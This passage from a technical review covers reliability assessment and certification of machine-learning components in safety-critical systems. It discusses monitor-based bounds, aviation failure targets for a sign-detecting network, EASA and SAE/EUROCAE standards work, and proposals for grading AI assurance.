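where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates when no shared cause is present. Littlewood and Rushby think a C of 10⁻⁷ could be plausible for a well-designed system, but they recommend 10⁻⁵, in line with a UK nuclear limit on claims about common causes.

| Shared cause, C | Main channel fails, P_A | Simple channel imperfect, P_B | Bound on the system's pfd |
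|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 1.1 × 10⁻³ |

The second row is Littlewood and Rushby's example, and the third comes from the textbook chapter *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture*. Once the product falls below C, improving either channel hardly helps. The last row could describe the aircraft if the learned pilot and the monitor both relied on the same satellite positioning system, and that system was badly wrong on one flight in 1,000. The positioning error alone would then contribute ten times as much risk as the product.

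An assessor who prefers confidence bounds can "multiply the claims and add the doubts", a rule that Littlewood and Rushby take from later work by Littlewood and Povyakalo. If the assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻² and 95% confident that p_B is below 10⁻², they can be at least 90% confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁴. The rule does not assume that the two beliefs are independent.

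### Where the monitor's number comes from

The best evidence that a monitor is perfect is a very simple design, a formal statement of what the monitor must do, and a machine-checked proof that the software does it. Engineers can generate some monitors automatically from the formal statement. The main remaining doubts are whether the statement is right and complete, and whether the proof tools are sound. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of P_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but they admit that nobody has experience of assessing such probabilities.

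A track record of earlier monitors could help, but it would have to be long. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* studies how to use the operating experience of similar earlier systems. Under Littlewood and Strigini's rule for repeated successes, an observer with no prior opinion would need to see 98 monitors, all of them perfect, to give the next one a 0.99 probability of being perfect.

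Testing may do little to support the claim that the monitor is perfect. A single failure disproves the claim, and Littlewood and Rushby would then replace the whole channel. Zhao and colleagues found that, under the most pessimistic assumptions, even unlimited failure-free testing need not raise confidence in perfection, because a monitor with a tiny pfd would produce the same record. They therefore suggest claiming only "quasi-perfection", a pfd so small that the monitor will probably never fail in its lifetime. For a reactor protection channel that faces two demands a year for 50 years, a pfd of 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance of no failures. Claiming quasi-perfection adds a term to the bound. In the aircraft example, a monitor with that pfd would raise the bound from 10⁻⁴ to about 2 × 10⁻⁴.

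A neural network works well as the main channel because the proof requires only a pfd for that channel. It can't serve as the monitor, since nobody expects a network to be perfect. If one network monitors another, the assessor must go back to multiplying two failure probabilities.

### Unneeded interventions and badly chosen limits

A monitor can also act when nothing is wrong. If it makes ten decisions a second and raises a false alarm once in a million, it will interrupt the system about every 28 hours. Littlewood and Rushby give this kind of failure its own probability of imperfection. If an unneeded intervention is dangerous, they suggest this probability may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. Testing can relax the requirement to about 10⁻³ by showing that even an imperfect monitor would rarely raise a false alarm.

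They describe two incidents in which the choice of what to monitor mattered more than the quality of the software. In May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data connection had failed. It triggered a reset that temporarily blanked the pilots' main displays. The roll rates were real, but the monitor was perfect in the sense that it did exactly what its designers had specified.

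In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because the tanks that fed them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer could no longer send commands to the pumps. An independent low-fuel monitor existed, but the warning system ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. If so, the attempt to prevent false alarms made the monitor ineffective when it was needed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier with little risk of false alarms.

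A probability of perfection therefore covers only whether the monitor correctly checks the property its designers chose. How well that property indicates danger varies by situation, so it needs a separate reliability estimate.

No simple property covers all the hazards of a self-driving car. The obvious monitor is a radar that triggers emergency braking, but Bloomfield and Rushby point out that forward collisions are only one danger, and cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories. San Francisco has also reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency crews, which a collision detector wouldn't detect. Some engineers reply that the cause of an emergency hardly matters in the last second, when a car can only brake or swerve. That is a fair point about collisions, but someone still has to show that the monitor triggers the right response.

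### Monitors that depend on learned perception

A more capable monitor needs the locations of pedestrians, which usually only a neural network can provide. Bloomfield and Rushby compare several arrangements, all built around a learned system that perceives its surroundings and chooses actions.

| Protection added | Can engineers assure the whole system? | Main consideration |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | Everything depends on the learned system |
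| A guard that checks actions against the same learned picture of the surroundings | No | If the picture omits a pedestrian, the guard can't protect that person |
| A guard with its own learned perception | No | It may help, but nobody can assure either picture |
| Two different perception systems that build one picture, plus a guard that uses it | Weakly | Errors can arise when the two are merged |
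| A conventional backup with its own simple sensing | Yes | Its interventions may be crude or too frequent |
| A conventional backup plus one of the guards above | Yes | The backup has to act less often |
| Several conventional backups, each for a narrow situation such as motorway driving | Yes | An assured detector must recognise the situation |

Pairing a learned component with a simple monitor works only if the backup covers every relevant hazard. A backup that keeps an aircraft inside a boundary may do this, but one that only brakes a car doesn't.

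A 2018 crash in Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian walking with a bicycle, showed the danger of merging. The car's sensors detected the victim 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept reclassifying the victim as a vehicle, a bicycle, other or unknown, and never correctly predicted the victim's path.

Bloomfield and Rushby favour layers of protection, as in a nuclear plant, where a limitation system usually corrects problems before the shutdown system has to act. Suppose a car's learned driver creates a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours, and a learned guard resolves 90% of these. The conventional backup has to brake hard only once in 10,000 hours. The safety case does not rely on the learned guard, so weak evidence about it is acceptable. If the guard resolves fewer than 90%, passengers experience more emergency stops, but the claim about the backup is unchanged.

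### Sensors that fail together

Several imperfect sensors might be able to take the place of one assured monitor. Adelard's 2021 study for ONR, whose performance figures are now mostly of historical interest, includes the arithmetic. If five independent sensors each give the right answer with probability 0.9, a majority of them is right with probability 0.991.

The study also requires evidence that the sensors fail independently, because heavy rain or an object missing from the training data could affect all of them at once. Suppose that a shared cause makes all five sensors wrong in 5% of situations, and that each sensor is still right 90% of the time overall. The majority is then wrong in about 5% of situations, instead of the 0.9% expected if the sensors failed independently.

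Repeated looks by one camera have the same weakness. The study quotes results on MOT16, a set of videos for testing pedestrian-tracking software. The most accurate tracker it lists found 75.6% of people's appearances in individual frames. If each miss were independent of the last, the chance of finding a person in fewer than 20% of just ten frames would be about one in 42,000. In fact, the tracker followed 21.9% of people for less than 20% of the time they were in view. Newer trackers perform better, but the pattern suggests that when the software misses a person in one frame, it often misses them in the following ones too. The study concludes that this "casts doubt" on any claim that more frames bring more reliability.

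In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, another 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that adding a second, different system probably makes the whole much safer. It adds much less to justified confidence, because nobody can say how much it helps in a particular case.

### When a monitor is feasible

Adelard's 2026 report for ONR separates monitors by what they observe.

An environment monitor checks whether the AI is operating in the conditions its developers intended. Limits on temperature or speed are easy to check, but whether an image has suitable lighting is much harder to check automatically. The operator may have to narrow the permitted conditions to ones that a simple device can check, or change the surroundings, for example by installing lamps and a light meter. Adelard advises against relying heavily on learned detectors of unfamiliar inputs.

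A health monitor looks for signs of trouble inside the AI component, typically a low confidence score. The score usually comes from the component itself and shares its weaknesses. Adelard warns against treating the score as a probability or using it in a reliability calculation.

A behaviour monitor keeps the output within safe limits. It is the most promising kind of monitor when those limits are simple, such as a boundary for a vehicle, a restricted range of movement for a robot, or an interlock on a valve. Tighter limits are easier to defend, but they remove some of the benefit of using AI. Adelard wants the normal operating range to lie inside both the region where the system is safe and the region where it works well. For a neural network, the second region may have no clear edge.

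The monitor also needs a safe action to take when it intervenes. A conventional program usually can't take over the AI's task, because if it could, the operator would have used it instead. The choices are usually to stop or to hand over to a person. But an aircraft can't stop in mid-air, and a person may need time to understand the situation.

The easiest case is one where the system can check an answer before anyone uses it. If an AI proposes a cooling layout and a trusted simulator can evaluate it, the AI can fail nine times out of ten without causing harm. But Adelard doubts that anyone could list all the safe sequences of actions for a fully autonomous system. A monitor could then detect a problem only after the system had entered an unsafe state, which may be too late.

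### Why Bloomfield and Rushby want understanding

The preference for monitors reflects Bloomfield and Rushby's broader view that testing alone can't justify the confidence that critical systems need, and that engineers must also understand how a system works and why it is safe. They argue partly that enough testing would take infeasibly long. They also argue that extrapolating from tests assumes the future will resemble the past, an assumption engineers can defend only by analysing the system for effects such as errors that build up over time.

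If engineers also understand a system well enough to be 95% confident that it has no faults, conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) lets them use a failure-free run to support a prediction about ten times as long. A manufacturer that expects 100,000 hours of operation in the first year can therefore start after 10,000 hours of failure-free testing, and each year's experience then supports the prediction for the next. The safety researcher Philip Koopman has criticised this approach when it rests only on tests and accumulated experience, but accepts it when there is a sound basis for the initial confidence.

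Bloomfield and Rushby think machine learning lacks this basis, because training produces behaviour that nobody can examine in enough detail. They therefore try to trust the learned parts as little as possible, which they call the dependability perspective. The alternative, which they call the trustworthiness perspective, is to seek assurance for the learned parts themselves through careful training, testing and internal safeguards. They see a spectrum between the two and accept that perception, in particular, needs some of both.

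### Assurance 2.0 and the search for doubts

Bloomfield and Rushby have also developed a stricter way of writing safety cases, called Assurance 2.0. It builds on claims, arguments and evidence (CAE) but allows only five kinds of step. A writer can make a vague claim precise, replace one claim with another that implies it, divide a claim into parts, calculate a value, or attach evidence. Each step should normally be deductive, so that the parent claim must be true if the claims below it are. In Rushby's 2015 account, the steps gave strong grounds but not proof.

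People writing a safety case must also look for defeaters, which are specific reasons why a claim or step might be wrong. For the unmanned aircraft, a defeater might be that the stored boundary is out of date, or that a strong wind could carry the aircraft across it after the guidance system takes over. The writers must refute each defeater or openly accept it as a remaining risk, and they keep it on record so that later reviewers can see how they dealt with it. They aim for an indefeasible case, meaning that they can't think of any new information that would change the conclusion.

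Evidence supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false. A run of 299 flights without a failure has a 74% chance if the learned pilot's pfd is 10⁻³ and a 5% chance if it is 10⁻², so it favours the lower figure by about 15 to 1. A certificate that the developers attended a training course would be almost as likely in either case, so it should count for very little.

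This is a good remedy for confirmation bias, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider one of the main dangers in safety cases. But it can only expose doubts that somebody thinks of. For a neural network, it is always possible to raise the defeater that some unexamined kind of input makes it fail. At present, nobody can refute that defeater for a network that interprets camera images, so whoever writes the safety case has to accept it as a risk or use a monitor to make it harmless.

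### The case for relying more on measured performance

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that testing may be enough for systems whose failures do limited harm, provided that the tests follow the operational profile. They exclude typical AI benchmarks, which do not follow that profile.

Waymo's low rate of injury crashes is a stronger argument because people can measure it without explaining the networks inside the cars. A regulator who required that explanation first would have kept the cars off the road.

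Engineers can also mistakenly believe they understand a system. Those who worked on the Boeing 737 MAX didn't deal properly with the failure of a single sensor, and two aircraft crashed. Adelard found that the link between recommended development techniques and actual reliability rests largely on experience with earlier systems, which is also a kind of measured performance, though poorly recorded.

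Adelard also allows a safety case to argue that an AI component is worth its risks because it prevents larger ones. A robot that sometimes drops a container may still be safer if it keeps workers away from radiation. That argument depends on measuring how often the robot fails and how much exposure it prevents.

Measurement covers only the version, conditions and kinds of harm that people have observed often enough to count. It is therefore most convincing for frequent, moderate harms, while a monitor is most valuable against rare, severe ones. Littlewood and Rushby's result uses both. It requires measurement of the learned component and detailed understanding of only the monitor. If the safety case assumes that the AI always fails, as participants in the 2023 nuclear pilot advised, the bound for the unmanned aircraft is 10⁻², the monitor's own probability of imperfection. Each tenfold improvement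 in the learned pilot's demonstrated pfd lowers that bound tenfold, until shared causes dominate.

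## An aircraft braking function: development levels and failure targets together

Littlewood and Rushby's result multiplies a measured failure probability for one component by a judgement about how well a team built the other. Civil aviation also requires different kinds of evidence for different components, in this case hardware and software. Hardware must meet a numerical failure target, while software has a development assurance level, which sets how rigorous its development must be and deliberately gives no failure probability. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, argues that a learned component needs both a failure target and an assurance level, and derives the target for a system that warns pilots about No Entry signs.

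### How severity sets the target and the level

Safety engineers first ask how each aircraft function could fail and what the worst credible effect would be. The severity of that effect determines both the development assurance level and the quantitative safety objective (QSO), which is the highest acceptable average probability of the failure. For large passenger aircraft, the two scales usually correspond as follows.

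| Severity | Typical effect | QSO per flight hour | Level | Objectives in DO-178C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 10⁻⁹ | A | 71 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 10⁻⁷ | B | 69 |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins or a much busier crew | 10⁻⁵ | C | 62 |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or a slightly busier crew | 10⁻³ | D | 26 |

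Moving from level B to level A makes the numerical target 100 times stricter but adds only two objectives from the software guidelines that the software must meet. Independent people must also do more of the checking. Both scales follow from severity, and the match between them is based on judgement rather than calculation, as it is in ONR's table of classes and claims.

Engineers then use a fault tree to divide each QSO among the components, and check that the hardware meets its share. Pai notes that standard practice leaves errors in conventional software out of the tree. In *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, Ellims (2024) draws on conversations with the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to report that its guidance sets the failure rate of software to zero, because nobody can reliably estimate the real one. Ellims disclaims expertise, but the account is consistent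 with Pai's. For AI, participants in the 2023 nuclear pilot instead assumed a failure probability of 1.

Leaving out the number is understandable for the strictest targets, since nobody can test software to 10⁻⁹ per hour. It is harder to defend at level D, where about 3,000 representative hours without a failure would support a claim of 10⁻³ per hour at 95% confidence.

### From a minor failure to a missed sign

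Pai adapts the aircraft emergency braking system from a 2024 study by Dmitriev and colleagues. A forward-facing camera films the airport surface as the aircraft taxis, and a neural network classifies each image as showing a No Entry sign or not. A fixed rule then determines whether enough images contain a sign, and if so, a controller alerts the crew or applies the brakes.

Pai considers only the alert, not the automatic braking. Pilots are supposed to see the signs themselves, so the alert is only a backup, and the hazard assessment rates a missing alert as minor. The derivation then runs from the aircraft down to the single image.

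1. A minor failure has a QSO of 10⁻³ per flight hour.
2. The fault tree allows the learned component to miss a sign with a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight. This is a tenth of what the QSO would allow over an average flight of four hours.
3. An aircraft meets two such signs on an average flight, so the limit is 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each. (Pai describes this figure as per flight or per taxi operation, but after the division by two it makes sense only per sign.) It is a pfd, with each sign as a demand.
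4. The system has twelve images in which to detect the sign. An aircraft taxiing at the maximum 30 knots covers 15.4 metres a second. The pilot's three-second reaction takes up 46 metres and braking another 20. If detection starts 85 metres from the sign, that leaves 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, enough for twelve images at about ten a second.
5. The fixed rule confirms a sign if at least six of the twelve images contain a detection, in any order. The component therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more.

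If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, and the misses are independent, the probability of failing to confirm it is

P(7 or more misses) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i from 7 to 12,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. For p = 0.1, the terms are as follows.

| Images missed | Probability |
|---|---|
| 7 | 4.68 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 8 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
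| 9 or more | 0.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Total | 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

The total is a quarter of the permitted 2 × 10⁻⁴. The component reaches the limit when p is about 0.124, and Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin. A network that misses the sign in one image out of ten would miss one sign in 20,000.

The network's allowable miss rate depends on how many detections the confirmation rule requires. The network could miss about 17% of images and still meet the limit if the rule required only five detections, but only about 8% if it required seven. Dmitriev and colleagues had chosen five detections and a miss rate of up to 19%, using a different formula that Pai considers poorly justified. With those settings, the system would miss about four signs in 10,000 by the formula above, which is twice the limit.

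Requiring fewer detections also makes it easier for stray ones to trigger a false alert. Pai's requirements do not yet cover false alerts, so a network that reported a sign in every image would satisfy all of them. Pai concedes that this omission makes the requirements too optimistic.

### What the network must achieve in tests

Pai defines the network's failure probability by the same sum over the operational profile used for ordinary programs. For a yes-or-no detector, Pai proves that this probability equals the generalisation error (the average error on new data) if every wrong answer counts as one error. This simple result lets engineers put a safety target and a machine-learning metric on the same scale.

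Nobody can observe the true generalisation error, so developers estimate it on a test set. For the sign detector, the test must show a miss rate of at most 10%, or equivalently a recall (the share of signs the network finds) of at least 90%. The true rate may be as high as 12.4%. Pai uses half of the difference, 1.2 percentage points, as the tolerance for error in the estimate, and allows a chance of one in 1,000 that the estimate is further off than that. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far a sample average strays from the true one, then gives the number of independent test images:

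n ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²), which comes to 26,393.

The inequality holds for any distribution of images, so it requires more than most cases need. Pai suggests a normal approximation as an alternative, which would require about 6,800.

One of the derived requirements looks too strict. Pai sets a "tolerable miss ratio" of 0.187 for any group of twelve images, which permits two misses but not three. A network that misses each image independently at the permitted 10% rate would have three or more misses in about 11% of groups, or one sign in nine. It would meet the requirement for a single image but fail this one, even though the rule for confirming a sign tolerates six misses.

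### When one miss makes the next more likely

The twelve images come from one camera within about a second, so they are not independent. Pai acknowledges this but says the binomial formula serves only to set requirements. Developers must verify the component against every requirement, including the limit for a whole sign, on real, correlated sequences of images.

That last condition is essential because, as in the AMLAS stop-sign example, a target per image does not limit the misses per sign. Here are three invented detectors that each miss the sign in 10% of images.

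| How the misses occur | Signs missed | Compared with the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Independently in every image | 1 in 20,000 | A quarter of it |
| In 90% of images for the hardest 1% of signs, and in about 9% for the rest | 1 in 100 | 50 times higher |
| In every image for 10% of signs, and in none for the rest | 1 in 10 | 500 times higher |

Pai also argues that random behaviour lies between a perfect detector and one that always fails, so any detector that meets the requirements will meet the QSO. The conclusion is true almost by definition if the requirements include the sign-level limit, but it is false if the image-level requirement is the only one.

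The independence assumption also makes stricter targets look easier to meet than they are. Suppose the pilots relied on the system and the assessment rated a missed sign as major. The limit would be 100 times lower, or 2 × 10⁻⁶ per sign if the fault tree kept the same proportions. By the formula, the network would only have to halve its miss rate per image, from 12.4% to about 6.2%. But if even one sign in 100,000 were unreadable to the network, halving the rate would not be enough.

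Developers therefore have to count missed signs. By the failure-free rule, supporting a claim of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign, or about 7,500 flights with two signs each. During development, a team can still use the image-level target to rule out networks that are clearly not good enough to be worth such a test.

### What assurance of the learning process adds

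All these calculations assume that the test images represent what the aircraft will encounter, and that assumption needs process evidence. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) developed the idea of "learning assurance" for this purpose. Aviation Today (2021) reported that EASA wanted assurance to focus more on data and training, and that it saw the main challenge as guaranteeing that a model trained on samples will perform adequately on unseen operational data.

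Conventional methods are much less effective for neural networks. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, gives the example of structural coverage, which measures how much of a program the tests have exercised. An unexercised branch in ordinary software may hide a fault, but every input to a neural network exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

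EASA's 2024 guidance defines learning assurance as the planned work that shows, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must also meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance" and generalise sufficiently. The definition of good process therefore includes a measured performance level, unlike in ordinary software practice. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the main objectives.

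- Developers must define what complete, accurate and correctly labelled data would be for the intended conditions, and verify the training, validation and test sets against that definition.
- They must choose performance metrics and test the model on independent data that reflect operation.
- They must give quantified bounds on how well the model generalises. Pai's sample-size calculation is one way to obtain such a bound, provided that the images are independent and representative.
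- They must document any change between the trained model and the version on the aircraft's computer, and show that it does not degrade the model's behaviour.

A reviewer of the sign detector could use the data records to check whether the test set includes wet surfaces, low sun and worn signs, and in what proportions. As with AMLAS, good records would make the measured miss rate more believable but would not lower it. EASA (2026) tells other regulators that they cannot separate a model's behaviour from the data and the learning process behind it. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out that regulators have not yet said which tools and methods they will accept for satisfying the objectives.

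EASA will at first accept learned components only below levels A and B, and only if developers trained them on labelled examples before entry into service. Bezzecchi and colleagues attribute these limits to limited operating experience and a lack of accepted assurance techniques. EASA also refuses to lower a learned component's level just because it is part of a larger system. If that also applies to systems with monitors, the learned pilot in the previous section would still need the full rigour of its level, even with a simple monitor guarding the boundary.

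### The joint standard and its critics

A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working since 2019 on a standard for learned components, numbered ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE. It adds a life cycle for the learned component between the existing standards for whole systems and those for individual software and hardware items. The life cycle covers requirements, data, model design and verification, and developers must then show that the trained model keeps its performance on the aircraft's hardware.

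SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on the seventh draft of the standard, limits the first issue to supervised learning that stops before deployment, and to level C at most. Developers therefore cannot use the standard if the hazard assessment calls for level A or B. The severity of a failure determines which objectives developers need to meet and which records they need. A later issue should cover more techniques, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

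The FAA, whose approval matters as much as EASA's, thinks the draft focuses too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. It wants something closer to a reliability claim. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the agency would have applicants state requirements for properties of the deployed model, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs and its sensitivity to small input changes, and supply evidence for each.

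Collins Aerospace used a small neural network to replace a slow algorithm that recommends cruising altitudes. The function is at level D because it only advises the pilot. Collins described the network's intended conditions, training data and test results, and the FAA approved a paper explaining how this evidence can meet the existing requirements.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Neither the joint standard nor EASA's new rules are final. SAE's first ballot ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's WG-114 still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026. The accompanying report of worked examples is not due until June 2027, so early users may have to interpret the standard without it.

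In November 2025, EASA proposed general specifications for trustworthy AI in NPA 2025-07. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the specifications to particular areas of aviation.

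Separately, EASA published a proposed third issue of its technical guidance in June 2026. According to EASA (2026), the proposal extends the guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation in which a person may be remote or absent. Comments closed on 12 August. Until the rules are final, EASA handles applications individually, through special conditions based on its guidance.

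### Does a failure target give false precision?

Members of the joint committee have disagreed about whether a learned model has a failure rate at all. Pai (2023) described this split in *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates* and wrote that the same one had long existed over ordinary software. Pai added that EASA's draft guidance accepted failure rates for learned models, which seemed to contradict EASA's position that software has none.

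Those who reject failure rates can cite the committee's 2025 presentation, which treats a deployed model as software that is "either correct and qualified" or incorrect and not qualified. On this view, a figure like 2 × 10⁻⁴ only looks scientific, because it depends on an assumed two signs per flight, a budget carried over from an earlier study and a distribution of images that nobody knows exactly. The calculation for a single image also assumes independence, which Pai admits is false.

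In a related dispute about ordinary software, Daniels and Tudor called it "flawed" to model a program's runs as a Bernoulli process, a series of independent trials with a constant chance of failure. Ladkin (2022), in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process*, answered that their examples did not meet the conditions for such a model. This defends the mathematics, but it also means that an engineer has to show that the conditions hold. They might roughly hold for whole approaches to different signs, but they don't hold for successive images.

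The best reply to the charge of false precision is that everyone involved knows the sign detector makes mistakes. When engineers find a fault in ordinary software, they can usually correct it, or record it as an open problem and explain why it is tolerable. They can't do this for every image a network might miss, so they accept a rate of error instead. A fault tree that gave the network a failure rate of zero would contain a number that engineers knew was wrong. The committee's presentation partly supports this reply, since it also equates safety in machine learning with "performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A model is "correct" in this sense only if it errs no more often than its requirement permits, and somebody has to derive that requirement from the effect of errors on the aircraft.

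The reply justifies setting a target, but the objection still applies to careless claims to have met it. If a team measured a miss rate of 9% per image, put it into the binomial formula and reported a failure probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ per sign, that figure would be falsely precise. Counting missed signs over thousands of varied approaches would avoid this problem.

The limit to levels C and D makes it feasible to collect enough failure-free hours. Demonstrating the usual targets at 95% confidence takes about 300,000 failure-free hours for level C and 3,000 for level D. A hundred aircraft that each flew 3,000 hours a year could log 300,000 hours in one year, with the learned component running in shadow mode while the crew operated the aircraft.

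## Proposals to grade the assurance that AI systems need

In civil aviation, the severity of a failure determines both the numerical reliability target and how rigorously the system must be developed. The safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508 similarly link reliability targets to development rigour. Most proposals for grading AI assurance either extend SILs or try to replace them.

### What a SIL promises

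For hardware, engineers can estimate a relay's failure rate from records of wear and compare it with the band for the required level. For software, they use the level to select development techniques from tables. A supplier applies the techniques for SIL 3 and sells the result as SIL 3 software, and buyers take that to mean a pfd between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³. Nobody has shown that the techniques achieve that figure. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces reservations about SILs to a 2001 paper by John McDermid titled "Software safety: where's the evidence?"

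A researcher could collect the evidence for the lower levels with little testing, for example by running 299 representative demands on each of 20 protection systems whose developers used SIL 2 techniques. About 15 of the 20 systems should finish without a failure if the techniques produce pfds near 10⁻³, but only one or none should if they produce pfds of 10⁻² or worse. The experiment needs some 6,000 simulated demands, which would take four days on one test rig at a minute each, but it would be hard to persuade 20 suppliers to take part.

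Levels also mean different things in different industries. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) compares the scales using approximate failure rates. Level D is the strictest level for cars, at about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, but Level D for aircraft software corresponds to about 10⁻³.

The case for levels is mostly practical. A plant may have hundreds of safety functions, and its engineers can't analyse each one as thoroughly as the reactor shutdown system. Levels let them concentrate on the functions whose failure would do the most harm. Levels also make contracts workable. An operator who orders a valve controller has to state the required quality before the product exists, and the supplier has to price it. If the contract specifies SIL 2, both know which activities and records are due, and an auditor can check those on delivery. If it specified only a pfd of 10⁻², they would still have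 to agree on an operational profile, an oracle, and who pays if a test fails.

These are good reasons to plan and buy software by level, but they don't justify entering the level's failure probability in a fault tree, which is what critics object to.

### Does a learned component fit the levels?

*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) separates setting a safety integrity level (SIL) from showing that a system has reached it. Hazard analysis treats the control system as a black box, so engineers can set the SIL for an AI system as they would for any other. A nursing robot that gives medicine and a driverless car would both need a SIL, but an assistance system normally wouldn't if a person can always override it. Only the rules for assessing whether a system meets its SIL may have to change.

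*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that choosing safety measures by safety integrity level (SIL) can hardly work for machine learning, and proposes assurance cases instead. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, give the main reason, which is that a learned component can produce wrong outputs even if its developers follow a reliable process perfectly. As they read the current standards, these do not allow a safety requirement to include an explicit probability of failing to meet it, although only requirements of that kind are realistic for a neural network.

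People often cite IEC 61508 as ruling AI out. *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act* (2022) interprets two tables in the standard's software part as advising against AI at SIL 2 and above, because AI may make software less predictable and harder to verify. But Morikawa and Matsubara describe the entry in one of those tables as covering AI for fault correction, where the objection is that the software reconfigures itself while running. A frozen image classifier doesn't do that, so the entry is a weaker argument against such a classifier than it first appears.

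Another common argument compares accuracy with the failure rates in the standards. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that railway functions at SIL 4, such as the interlocking on the Copenhagen Metro, must cause fewer than 10⁻⁸ hazards per hour, while AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy. The two figures have different units. A classifier that is 99% accurate and reads ten images a second makes 360 errors an hour. To stay within SIL 4, no more than one in 36 billion of those errors could lead to a hazard. A classifier acting alone could not realistically meet that target, so the paper's conclusion is right for that case. However, the number of errors that become hazards also depends on the rest of the railway, so it can't be determined from accuracy alone.

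Morikawa and Matsubara list five ways to bring a learned component closer to the standards. Each supplies different evidence.

| Approach | What it supports |
|---|---|
| An independent monitor that stops the component or substitutes a safe value | Safety of the whole system |
| Three or more networks of different design | Reliable output |
| Assessment of the learning process | A reliable process |
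| A measured rate of dangerous failures | Reliable output |
| A record of earlier use | Both the process and the output |

With a monitor, the network no longer needs an assurance level, and the monitor takes the one the network would have had. EASA, by contrast, does not accept the surrounding system as a reason to lower a learned component's level.

Diemert and colleagues proposed a more direct extension in *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They combine the SIL from the hazard analysis with a rating of how complex the component's task is, based on how varied its inputs and how unpredictable its outputs are. The result, an "AI-SIL", guides the choice of development and verification techniques. This sensibly directs more effort at harder tasks, but like the original SIL, an AI-SIL prescribes techniques without showing what failure probability they achieve.

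### The nuclear proposals

In a 2021 study for ONR, Adelard suggested grading by autonomy as well as by criticality, which is how much the component contributes to safety. It combined the two into "assurance challenge levels" (ACLs), with ACL4 the hardest. The table includes examples from the study.

| Safety criticality | Advice to an operator | Advice and supervised action | Full automation for part of the mission |
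|---|---|---|---|
| Low | ACL1: video feed with added personnel data | ACL2 | ACL3: exploratory rover |
| Medium | ACL2: alert to abnormal behaviour in process vessels | ACL3: choosing which camera feed an operator sees | ACL4: autonomous crane |
| High | ACL3: alarm for possible faults in the reactor core | ACL4: control system whose key decisions need an operator's approval | ACL4: fully autonomous protection system |

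Adelard called the levels illustrative and did not attach techniques or failure probabilities to them. An ACL therefore contains no reliability claim that could mislead anyone, but it also provides no guidance on what a developer should do. ACLs are most useful for deciding the order in which to deploy systems. Adelard recommended starting with simpler, less critical systems and applying the lessons to harder ones.

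The study also defined three levels of understanding that people responsible for a system might need to show.

| Level | What the responsible people should understand |
|---|---|
| 1 | How reliable the product is in its intended use and how that was measured; how the learning method works; whether the product keeps learning in service |
| 2 | What the training data cover, and so where the product is extrapolating; in broad terms, why it made its decisions |
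| 3 | Past and hypothetical decisions in detail, with reasons a person can follow |

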